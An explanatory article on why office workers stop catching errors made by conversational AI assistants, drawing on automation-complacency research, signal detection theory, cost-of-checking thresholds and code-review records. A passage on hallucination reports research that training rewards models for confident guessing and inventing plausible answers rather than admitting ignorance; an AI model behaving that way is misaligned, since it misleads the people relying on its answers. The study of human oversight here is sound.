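# Why workers stop catching errors made by conversational AI assistants

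## What catching an error involves and how misses are measured

A conversational assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Microsoft's Copilot, is an AI system that answers requests in ordinary language over several turns. Office workers use them to summarise reports, draft letters and look things up. Because some of the answers are wrong, employers usually expect the person who asked to catch the mistakes. Human factors specialists, who study how people work with machines, have observed this kind of checking for decades in cockpits, control rooms and clinics. They have found that people tend to catch fewer errors as they come to rely on a system.

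Suppose an office worker asks an assistant to summarise a forty-page report on customer service. According to the report, complaints fell by 12% over the year, from 1,240 to 1,090, but the summary gives the drop as 21%. The worker reads the summary, finds it clear and pastes it into a briefing, and a manager repeats the 21% figure to the board.

In real cases, an error can go further before anyone stops it. West Midlands Police, in England, used a false claim from Copilot to help justify a ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters at a match in Birmingham, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. The claim concerned a match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The *Spectator*'s Steerpike column reports that the chief constable first told MPs that the force did not use AI and that the mistake came from a Google search, then apologised for giving them incorrect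 evidence.

Surveys suggest that such slips are common. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reported that more than six in ten financial services professionals believe an AI error has reached client work. In *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* (Gaetano, 2026), 26% of executives said that internal audits had found AI errors that had already reached the board or an outside audience. These figures don't measure the miss rate, which is the share of an assistant's wrong answers that people let through. Calculating it would require knowing how many errors the assistants made in total, including the ones that staff quietly fixed.

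### The steps from error to correction

To remove the incorrect 21% from the briefing, the worker must do several things, roughly in order. They must look at the figure instead of skimming past it, and doubt it. Next is verification, which means checking an answer against a source other than the answer itself, in this case the original report. Rereading the summary does not count. The worker must also recognise the error when they see the evidence. Someone who opens the report at the table for a single region can check conscientiously and still miss it. Finally, the worker must correct the briefing.

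The chance of a correction is the product of the chances of these steps:

P(correction) = P(look) × P(doubt | look) × P(verify | doubt) × P(recognise | verify) × P(correct | recognise)

The vertical bar means "given", so each factor is the chance of a step given that all the earlier steps happened. The formula therefore doesn't assume the steps are independent.

If a worker succeeds at each of the five steps 95% of the time, they correct 77% of errors. At 90% per step they correct 59%, and at 80% they correct 33%, so a worker who is fairly good at every step can still miss two thirds of errors. Reporting is a sixth step, because a worker who fixes the briefing and tells nobody leaves colleagues exposed to the same fault. At 90% per step, the worker both corrects and reports 53% of errors.

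Two offices can correct the same share of errors but fail at different steps. If workers look at only half of the answers but complete each later step 90% of the time, they correct 33% of errors, the same as in the office where every step succeeds 80% of the time. Better search tools for verification would help these workers very little, because they never look at half of the errors. Even perfect verification would raise their rate only from 33% to 36%.

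In practice, checking does not always follow this chain of steps. An expert may recognise a wrong figure on sight, without consulting a source, and a suspicious worker may reject an answer without finding the fault in it. Separating the steps is still useful, and Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) draw a similar distinction between skepticism, verification and reliance in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. The protection a human adds is limited by the success rates of the steps multiplied together. This helps explain a warning from the European Union's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), that adding a human to a decision process does not in itself ensure better outcomes.

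### Why the false statements are fluent

Whether a worker doubts an answer depends partly on how it reads, and the way developers build assistants makes their false statements read as smoothly as their true ones. An assistant is built on a large language model, a program that has learned the statistical patterns of an enormous body of text and uses them to generate new text. Developers first fit the model to that text (pretraining) and then refine its behaviour (post-training). A plausible false statement from such a model is usually called a hallucination.

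In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation treats each stage of training separately. For pretraining, they compare writing a valid answer with the easier task of sorting valid answers from invalid ones. They prove that a model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in sorting, if wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Some facts follow no pattern that would help with the sorting. For example, a person's name doesn't reveal their birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect a freshly pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains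 no mistakes.

Post-training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the standard tests discourage this, because most of them give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would lose 0.4 points on average, and "I don't know" would be the better choice. Developers who tune their models to do well on the usual tests therefore tune them to guess, and to give specific guesses such as a date, because a vague answer like "sometime in autumn" earns nothing.

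Human preferences may add to this. Developers often train models on the judgements of people who compare answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that these raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. A model can then earn more reward for inventing a plausible answer than for answering "I don't know".

Sources disagree somewhat about why models make these errors. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article on how to study AI hallucinations, attributes them to models predicting the next most likely word, and holds that web search and filters reduce the errors but don't eliminate them. Kalai and colleagues put little weight on word-by-word prediction, since people also speak one word at a time, and attribute the errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language at all. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a stronger result,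 a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input, but also cites evidence that larger models judge their own answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions reasonably well. So a model may contain some of the information a worker would need to doubt an answer, but not include it in the answer.

The wrong figure in the briefing contradicts a document that the worker supplied, so the worker can catch it by opening that document. Specialists call this kind of error an intrinsic hallucination. A false birthday contradicts only facts outside the supplied documents, so the worker has to find a source before checking it.

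### Complacency, bias and two kinds of error

Studies of automation use four terms that writers on AI often confuse. One is automation complacency, which means monitoring a usually reliable system less closely than its remaining errors and their consequences justify. Someone who spot-checks one answer in fifty may be using time sensibly if the system hardly ever errs and errors on the task do little harm.

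Automation bias occurs when a person making a decision uses the system's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence themselves. In the example, a worker might stop opening most reports because the last thirty summaries were fine. This is complacency if the thirty-first summary needed checking. A worker who does consider whether complaints fell sharply, but relies on the summary to settle the question, shows automation bias.

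This can lead to omission and commission errors. A worker makes an omission error by failing to act on a problem because the system did not flag it. For instance, an assistant lists the risks in a contract but leaves out an unusual termination clause, and the worker signs. A commission error is following wrong advice, as with the 21%. The two errors require different checks. The worker can check a false statement against the source, but finding a missing risk requires a fresh reading of the contract because nothing in the list points to it.

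The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concluded that complacency and bias are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, that attention is central to both, and that they affect experts as well as novices.

### Sorting the outcomes

Each answer is either right or wrong, and the worker either accepts it or does not, which gives four possible outcomes. An answer that leaves out something essential counts as wrong, so these outcomes also cover omission errors.

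| | Worker accepts the answer | Worker rejects or changes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant is wrong** | Miss (overreliance) | Hit: the worker catches the error |
| **Assistant is right** | Correct acceptance | False alarm (underreliance) |

Each row has its own total, so the miss rate is misses divided by all wrong answers, and the false alarm rate is false alarms divided by all right answers. If H is the share of wrong answers the worker flags and F is the share of right answers the worker flags, the miss rate is 1 − H and the false alarm rate is F. H measures the steps up to and including recognition, but not correcting or reporting, which come later.

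Neither rate means much alone, because a worker who rejects everything has a miss rate of zero but is useless as a checker. Signal detection theory addresses this by splitting performance into two quantities. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a framework for people who oversee AI. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* applied it to a task close to office work. Participants in two online experiments validated information that an AI had extracted, and how well they detected errors depended on how the information was presented.

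In the theory, the worker's impression of each answer is a point on a scale of suspiciousness. The impressions of right answers form one bell curve along the scale, and those of wrong answers form another. Wrong answers look more suspicious on average, but the curves overlap, so some wrong answers look less suspicious than some right ones. The worker sets a threshold and flags every answer above it.

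Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28. A d′ of 0 means that the worker cannot tell wrong answers from right ones. Response bias, written c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two peaks:

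c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Because of the minus sign in front, a positive c means the worker is reluctant to call an answer wrong, and a negative c means the worker does so readily.

Papers differ in the sign they give c and in which outcomes they count as hits and false alarms, and either difference can reverse the meaning of a finding. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formula for c with a minus sign and note that some authors omit it, which reverses the meaning. The entry on the subject in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science is inconsistent, giving a person who says yes too readily a c of −1 but later printing the formula without the minus sign. *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, a chatbot experiment by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, counts agreement with a correct answer as a hit and agreement with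 a false one as a false alarm. This leaves d′ unchanged but flips the sign of c, so a participant described as "conservative" in that paper is slow to believe the chatbot and would count as quick to flag errors under the definitions above.

### How accuracy can rise while misses double

In a hypothetical example, two workers check the same 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. The wary worker flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, while the trusting worker flags 50% and 2%, respectively. A third column shows the outcome if nobody checks.

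| | Wary worker | Trusting worker | No checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |
| F | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| Right answers flagged | 90 | 18 | 0 |
| Answers judged correctly | 89.0% | 93.2% | 90.0% |
| d′ | 2.12 | 2.05 | undefined |
| c | 0.22 | 1.03 | undefined |

The trusting worker misses two and a half times as many errors as the wary worker but scores 4.2 points higher on overall accuracy. Their d′ is nearly the same, so they are about equally able to tell good answers from bad, and they differ almost entirely in their threshold for flagging an answer as wrong. Because right answers are nine times as numerous as wrong ones, the trusting worker's higher threshold results in 30 fewer hits but 72 fewer false alarms. The wary worker's overall accuracy is even lower than it would be with no checking.

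Which worker an employer should prefer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The two workers are equally good if a missed error does 2.4 times as much harm as a needless challenge to a right answer. Above that ratio, the wary worker is better. The ratio will often be well above 2.4 when a wrong figure reaches a board, since a needless challenge may take a few minutes with the report.

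Judging checkers by overall accuracy therefore rewards them for letting errors pass, and the reward grows as the assistant improves. To get the most judgements right, a worker should flag an answer only when it is more likely wrong than right. With 10% of answers wrong and a d′ of 2.1, that puts c at about 1.05, almost exactly the trusting worker's value. If the assistant improves until only 1% of its answers are wrong, c rises to about 2.2, and a worker who follows the rule catches roughly one error in eight. Splitting the results by whether the AI was right avoids this problem. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, did so with 416 raters and found that they corrected fewer of the AI's errors when assisted, even where overall accuracy rose.

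Separating threshold from sensitivity also helps in choosing a remedy. Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the cause is usually a change in response bias, which has led to remedies that would fail if the inspectors were losing sensitivity. A stern reminder that assistants make mistakes might only lower the office worker's threshold, so that the worker catches more errors but also challenges more right answers. Opening the source report gives the worker new evidence, which can raise sensitivity (d′).

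d′ is independent of the threshold only if both curves are normal and equally wide. Checking this requires graded confidence ratings, not just accept-or-reject data. Small samples are also a problem. If a participant sees nine wrong answers and catches none, H is 0 and its z is minus infinity. Researchers commonly add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of wrong answers, which gives an H of 0.05, and correct the false-alarm rate the same way. This makes the result usable, but it is still based on nine answers.

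Measuring misses is also harder when workers accept some answers unread. Suppose the wary worker gets busy, examines a random half of the answers, and accepts the rest without reading them. H falls to 0.40 and F to 0.05. The worker now misses 60 errors instead of 20, overall accuracy rises from 89.0% to 89.5%, and d′ drops from 2.12 to 1.39, as if the worker had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the worker still judges the answers they read as well as before. H and F alone cannot distinguish this worker from one who reads everything but is worse at spotting errors. To tell them apart, a researcher needs a record of what the person looked at, such as eye tracking or a log of opened documents.

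## Why people check less as a system proves reliable

Suppose the worker who pasted the wrong figure into the briefing opened every source report in their first week with the assistant, but only about one in five by the third month. Nobody told them to check less, and they would probably still say that checking matters. Human factors researchers explain this decline mainly through attention, because a person with several tasks looks least often at the one that seems to need no help.

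### How a rare failure falls between looks

A person can look closely at only one thing at a time, so tasks compete for attention. A task that goes wrong without constant handling, such as steering, takes most of it. An automated task rarely needs intervention, and a person who repeatedly finds nothing wrong checks it less often. When the automation eventually fails, the failure causes damage before the person checks again.

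A pilot who glances at a gauge every two minutes has a 50% chance of seeing, in time, a fault that shows for one minute before it does harm. Glancing every ten minutes lowers the chance to 10%, although the pilot's eyesight and knowledge haven't changed. Similarly, a worker who opens the source for one summary in five can catch at most a fifth of the errors that only the source would reveal, even though a wrong summary stays available to check.

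Incident reports fit this account. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes an analysis of 143 aviation incidents from 1986 to 1992 in which failure to monitor was the main problem. The most common reason was distraction by another task, ahead of over-reliance on automation. An earlier example of such distraction is the crash of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami in December 1972. The crew were busy with a landing-gear light that would not come on and didn't notice that the autopilot had stopped holding their altitude.

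Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested this in the laboratory in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any the routine missed. The routine's detection rate stayed either low or high throughout for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

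After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose routine varied in reliability. One of the constant routines was always poor, so steadiness seems to have mattered as well as quality. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. This is the study's best evidence for the attentional account, since people could evidently spot the failures when they had no steering or fuel to manage.

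The automation in these sessions failed repeatedly, whereas a pilot might wait years for a real system to fail. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, therefore had the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. Participants who had other tasks to do were more likely to detect the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. Those who had only the complex monitoring task detected it equally well in both periods. However, detection also declined on a simple monitoring task, so competition between tasks can't fully explain the decline. Monotony probably contributes too.

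### How the habit strengthens itself

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey combined such findings into one model in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. In the model, how closely someone monitors a system depends on the person, the situation and the automation. Someone who is well disposed towards automation, has a heavy workload and uses a consistently reliable system is especially likely to withdraw attention from it. Because the system is usually right, nothing bad happens, and the person becomes readier to withdraw attention next time. Noticing a failure makes the person less ready to do so, but someone who looks less also notices fewer failures.

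Suppose that five of every 100 summaries are wrong and that checking a summary against its source reveals 80% of errors. A worker who checks all 100 will find about four errors. A worker who checks a random 20 will find 0.8 on average, and has a 44% chance of finding none. The assistant is just as unreliable in both cases, but the second worker may well conclude that it has improved.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, which fits their finding that experts show it too. Based on their model, this may be because practice with a reliable system consists mostly of checking and finding nothing wrong. They also concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Researchers have also tested more specific remedies, such as exposing trainees to deliberate failures or periodically handing an automated task back to the operator.

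Evidence on the model's personal factors is harder to interpret. Gawron describes an experiment in which 40 students monitored an automated system while steering and managing fuel. Students who scored high on a complacency questionnaire were worse at monitoring, but they were also worse at steering, so they had not simply moved their attention to the manual work. Complacency scores correlated strongly (0.71) with scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice street signs. The complacency questionnaire may therefore partly measure general absent-mindedness.

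The amount of automation also matters. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey pooled 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it made people perform worse when the automation failed. This harm was most likely when the automation selected actions rather than only analysing information. In an office, that is roughly the difference between an assistant that recommends which branch to close and one that summarises complaints. An employer who judges an assistant by how work goes on ordinary days will notice the benefits long before the harm.

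People who do look also miss more when there is rarely anything to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to search cluttered images for a tool. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Karen Feigh (2026), in *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden*, compares checking AI output to airport security screening, where inspectors easily conclude that a rare threat is absent.

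After later experiments, researchers attributed much of the effect to response bias, meaning that searchers become less willing to report a target when targets are rare. They also give up sooner. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct a hasty answer, which suggests that some misses were physical slips in giving the answer. Reading a summary is a different task from searching an image, so the percentages may not apply in offices, but the direction of the effect probably does. As an assistant improves, a worker is likely to open fewer sources and to read those less suspiciously.

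### The dispute over the word "complacency"

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a missed failure does not prove poor monitoring. A person who must watch several instruments will miss some failures even if they divide their attention as well as possible. To show that someone was complacent, a researcher must first work out how often an ideal monitor would check the instruments, and then show that the person checked less often. Otherwise the explanation is circular, because the only evidence of complacency is the miss it is meant to explain.

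Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) made a broader version of this objection in *Human factors and folk models*. They argued that "complacency" replaces one label with another instead of breaking the behaviour down into measurable parts. An investigator can apply the label after almost any accident involving automation, and no observation would count against it.

The 1993 experiment is only partly open to this criticism. It showed that people detect fewer failures under particular conditions, and that finding holds whatever it is called. But it didn't show that the participants should have looked more often. If steering errors had much worse consequences than missed malfunctions, it could have been sensible to neglect the malfunctions.

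*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to supply the missing standard for good monitoring. It assigned penalties to the ways a participant in a flight simulation could divide their attention, and calculated the strategy with the lowest total penalty. That strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but became more efficient over time. The results support the claim that these people monitored poorly, but cast doubt on the usual explanation that they grew complacent.

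### When a check is worth its cost

Office work needs a simpler standard, because a worker usually decides about one answer at a time. The worker should check an answer when the expected saving exceeds the cost of the check:

p × d × L > c

Checking an answer is worthwhile when p × d × L > c, where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that a check finds the error, L is the loss if the error passes, and c is the cost of the check. Dividing both sides by d × L shows that checking is worthwhile when the error rate p is above a threshold of c / (d × L).

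Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and finds 80% of errors, and each error that gets through loses the organisation 480 minutes, or one working day. Checking saves time on average when the error rate is above a threshold of 5 / (0.8 × 480), or 1.3%. The worker should therefore check every answer if one in 50 is wrong, but can reasonably skip the check if only one in 100 is. Complacency can then be given a testable definition as failing to check when the error rate is above the threshold.

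The rule may also explain why the sampling model produced the same best strategy at every level of reliability. When a glance takes very little effort and a missed failure has serious consequences, even the most reliable automation in an experiment may fail often enough to exceed the threshold.

Many workers bear only part of the loss from an error. If the organisation loses 480 minutes but the worker loses only 120, the worker's threshold is 5 / (0.8 × 120), or 5.2%. At error rates between 1.3% and 5.2%, checking benefits the organisation but takes the worker more time than it saves them. The table shows the expected time lost over 100 answers when 3% are wrong.

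| Minutes per 100 answers | No checks | Every answer checked |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent checking | 0 | 500 |
| Loss from errors that pass | 1,440 | 288 |
| Total cost to the organisation | 1,440 | 788 |
| Total cost to the worker, who bears a quarter of the loss | 360 | 572 |

A worker who skips these checks may have correctly judged that checking isn't worth the time for them. Reminding them that assistants make mistakes would do little, because they may already know the error rate. It would help more if the employer set aside time for checking. If the worker then also bore only a quarter of the burden of checking, their threshold would fall back to 1.3%.

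Other writers describe the same split between those who skip checks and those who bear the consequences. According to HKU's *The Verification Shift* (2026), reviewers who face no consequences for errors will naturally give less attention to checking, and those rewarded mainly for speed will tend to approve work without proper scrutiny. *AI Debt* compares unchecked AI output to a loan that someone other than the borrower often has to repay.

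The threshold also depends on how well people check and how much each check costs. Finding 80% of errors is optimistic for difficult material. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that in Shi and colleagues' study of 416 raters, people working alone caught 36.7% of an AI's errors and people with an AI assistant caught 20.6%. Using those rates instead of 80% raises the organisation's threshold from 1.3% to 2.8% and 5.1% respectively. People who are worse at finding errors therefore have less reason to look, even though just as many errors are present.

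Longer tasks can have a similar effect. Checking will become harder and slower as AI systems take on longer and riskier work, according to an article from MIT's Sloan business school. If a check takes 30 minutes instead of 5, the organisation's threshold rises from 1.3% to 7.8%, unless the possible loss grows too. The possible loss often does grow on high-risk work, so a long check may still be worthwhile there.

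Having to repair errors gives workers less reason to look for them. Feigh points out that finding an error starts another round of correction and rechecking, and cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake when the fix took more work. If a repair takes the worker an hour, finding an error saves them 60 minutes instead of 120, so their threshold doubles to 10.4%. The organisation's threshold rises only slightly, to 1.5%, because an hour is small compared with the loss that a successful check prevents.

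The error rate, p, is the hardest quantity to know. In the previous section's example, a worker stopped opening reports because the last thirty summaries were fine. Even if the worker had checked all thirty and found no errors, the error rate could easily be 5% or more. If checks find 80% of errors, the worker would need about 290 clean checks in a row to be 95% confident that the rate was below the 1.3% threshold. Some checking is therefore worth doing just to learn the error rate, even after a long run of good answers.

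Workers can also go wrong by relying on the average error rate. Suppose 90% of requests are routine and have an error rate of 0.1%, while the other 10% involve unusual calculations and have an error rate of 9.1%. The overall rate is 1%, so a worker who applies the threshold to the average will check nothing, even though the unusual calculations are well worth checking. Feigh cites evidence that people tend to see an AI agent as either capable or incapable, which would encourage this mistake.

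### What workers report about checking

Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, uses the term "verification burden" for the time and mental effort workers spend deciding whether AI output is accurate and suitable. She argues that checking is a different job from writing. A writer can usually tell when a draft is good enough, but a checker has no obvious point at which to stop, because there may be no mistake to find and the checker doesn't know which part to search or what kind of mistake to expect.

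Checking is also unrewarding. Writing produces visible progress, but an hour of checking may show only that nothing was wrong. Feigh describes an executive assistant who found enough problems in AI-drafted itineraries and briefings that she now sets aside time to check them thoroughly. A colleague whose AI made fewer errors would find less in the same amount of time, and might be tempted to stop checking.

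Surveys differ on how often people check AI output. Lockey and Gillespie (2025) report in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that sells advice on AI, helped fund their research. As an example of the consequences, Lockey and Gillespie cite Deloitte Australia's apology for a A$440,000 report for the Australian government that contained multiple AI-generated errors.

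Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 chatbot users, mostly students, who took part without payment. Of these, 67% agreed that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it, though someone who usually checks may still have skipped it on occasion. When Pyae asked which outputs they always verify, 68% chose factual content but only 52% chose numbers. By their own account, nearly half would not always check a figure like the 21% in the briefing.

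Pyae also found almost no correlation between how much people trusted a chatbot and how often they said they checked it (r = 0.01). This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that people check less as trust grows, because the survey compared different people at one moment, while the attentional account concerns how one person's checking changes with experience. The survey also measured trust and checking with only one question each. When Pyae excluded five participants who had given the same answer to every scaled question, the correlation became slightly negative (−0.12) but was still not statistically significant. A weak link between trust and checking therefore remains possible.

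Checking and fixing AI output also takes up much of the time that AI saves. Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *AI 'brain fry' shows the hidden cost of workplace automation* cites a January 2026 survey by Workday, a business software company that sells AI products. In that survey, 85% of employees said AI saved them between one and seven hours a week, but they lost 40% of that time to correcting, rewriting or fact-checking its output. The 40% figure combines checking with rewriting, so it doesn't measure how many answers employees checked.

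Such estimates depend on people judging their own time, which they may do badly. Feigh cites a randomised trial in which experienced software developers believed AI had made them faster, although they took 19% longer with it. Records of what people did are more reliable, and software companies keep unusually good ones.

### What a flat revert rate can show

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses such records from a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests. These are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they become part of the product. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

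The company reached its target. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, and the share of changes that reversed an earlier one did not rise. A manager might conclude that the developers had doubled their output without letting more errors through.

The review records complicate that conclusion. The number of changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes that humans reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. These figures imply that roughly nine times as many changes went without human review as before.

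The number of code changes with a human comment rose by about two thirds, but the total number of changes grew faster. After adjusting for author, month and size, He and colleagues found that AI-written changes were about as likely as others to get a human review, and drew about 9% more comments. Overload explains this pattern better than special trust in AI does. As in the flight simulation, people had limited attention and more things competing for it.

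A change is reverted only if it is faulty, reviewers miss the fault, a developer notices it later, and the team decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 changes are faulty, reviewers miss 20 of those, and developers later notice and undo 10. If review becomes weaker, reviewers might miss 32. But if developers also examine the product less closely, they might still undo only 10. The revert rate would be 1% in both cases, although 60% more faults would reach the product in the second.

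The flat revert rate is still informative, because faults that break a product immediately are hard to overlook, and many more of them would probably have led to more reverts. He and colleagues read their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but add that defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain can go unreverted. They also found that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes. Without the company's records of reported faults, they could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old defects or with new ones in AI-written code.

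Less human review may have been the right choice. If the AI reviewers caught many faults, or the coding tools made fewer, then each change was less likely to contain an error, and some changes may no longer have been worth a human check. The revert rate can't show whether this happened, because it depends on people noticing the faults that got through. The company could find out by having experienced developers re-examine a random sample of accepted changes, or by planting known faults before review and counting how many pass.

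## Why people accept wrong advice

A worker can check a wrong answer against its source and still accept it if they read only the part of the source that relates to the answer. Suppose the worker with the customer service report asks the assistant why complaints fell, and the assistant replies that a new phone system shortened waiting times. The worker searches the report for "phone", finds a paragraph about the new system and puts the explanation in the briefing. They miss a passage ten pages later about the company's decision to stop counting complaints made on social media, which accounts for most of the fall.

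This is a commission error. More frequent checks of the same kind would not have prevented it, because the advice had already influenced what the worker looked for.

### How advice changes a judgement

Advice gives people a hypothesis that they would have to form themselves if they worked alone. People tend to stay too close to a starting point like this, even after learning things that should move them away from it. Psychologists call this anchoring. People also mostly look for evidence that would exist if the hypothesis were true, and the hypothesis affects how they interpret ambiguous evidence.

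It can still be sensible to listen to advice. Bayes' rule, from probability theory, describes how far a piece of evidence should change a belief:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × strength of the evidence

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a physician considers two diagnoses, A and B, equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. An assistant that picks the right diagnosis in 80% of such cases recommends A. The odds on A rise to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%, and the physician is right to lean towards it.

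Suppose three test results come back, each as likely under A as under B. These should leave the odds at 4 to 1. But a physician who has A in mind might read each result as twice as likely under A, which would raise the odds to 32 to 1, or a 97% chance of A. The results then seem to confirm the advice independently, although the physician would not have read them that way without the advice.

Such a physician is hard to correct. Suppose a further finding is ten times as likely under B as under A. It would lower odds of 4 to 1 in favor of A to 0.4 to 1, a 29% probability of A, and the physician would switch to B. But it would lower odds of 32 to 1 only to 3.2 to 1, or 76%, and the physician would stay with A. If they stopped ordering tests after the third result, they would never see the finding.

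### False prompts in a flight simulation

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students who flew a simplified flight simulation with and without a computerised aid. All eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges for readings in the red zone, and pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map. For half of them, the aid announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid sometimes was not.

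The aid sometimes gave no prompt when the students needed to respond. Students with the aid missed 41% of these events (omission errors), while students without one missed 3% of the same events, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). At other times the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed it in 65% of cases (commission errors).

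Skitka's report to NASA, in *Automation*, gives more detail on what appears to be the same experiment. The simulation contained 100 events. The aid missed six of them and gave wrong instructions on another six. Of the 39 students who had the aid, only one never followed a wrong instruction, and nine followed all six.

Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. According to the published article's abstract, the group without the aid performed better, but by these totals that was true only where the aid failed. As with the trusting worker in the earlier example, the aided students' better overall performance hid a much higher miss rate.

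On average, the students estimated that 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. They obeyed wrong instructions even though they believed the aid made mistakes and had a reliable gauge on the same screen.

Linda Skitka, who led the research, suggested several reasons to Aviation Today. People prefer the course that takes the least mental effort, they work less hard when they share a task, and they may treat a computer as an authority. The questionnaire results give some support to the idea of shared responsibility, because students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility followed more wrong instructions (r = 0.66). However, they answered after the flights, so some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves.

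The experiment has a control group only for omission errors. Both groups faced the same six unannounced events, but students without the aid received no instructions that could lead them into commission errors. The experiment therefore cannot show whether students would have followed the same wrong instructions from a person.

### Pilots who saw a fire that was not there

Professional pilots make these errors too. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, which show flight information on computer screens. The pilots flew simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Before flying, the pilots had been reminded that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Almost all of them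 shut down the engine anyway.

In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that a warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They knew the right rule but did not apply it, so a test of their knowledge would not have revealed the problem.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots, when describing how they had made their decisions, tended to "remember" cues that had not been there. A pilot who shut down the engine might recall other signs of fire. Expecting a fire may have changed what the pilots perceived at the time, or they may have filled in the missing evidence later, and it is impossible to tell which from their recollections. Either way, an employer can't rely on asking workers whether they checked an answer, because they may sincerely remember confirming evidence that didn't exist.

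Aviation Today also mentions a separate study in which 25% of pilots using paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the problem automatically. If shutting it down was a mistake, as the article implies, this study provides the comparison that the student experiment lacked. But it compares two kinds of equipment, not the same advice from a machine and from a person.

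Kathleen Mosier later argued in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (2009) that many if not most errors of judgement in electronic cockpits are of this kind, where pilots fail to notice that one reading doesn't fit the others. Pilots once judged height and distance by looking out of the window, where every cue was somewhat unreliable. Now they mostly read precise instruments, so their main task is to notice when the readings conflict.

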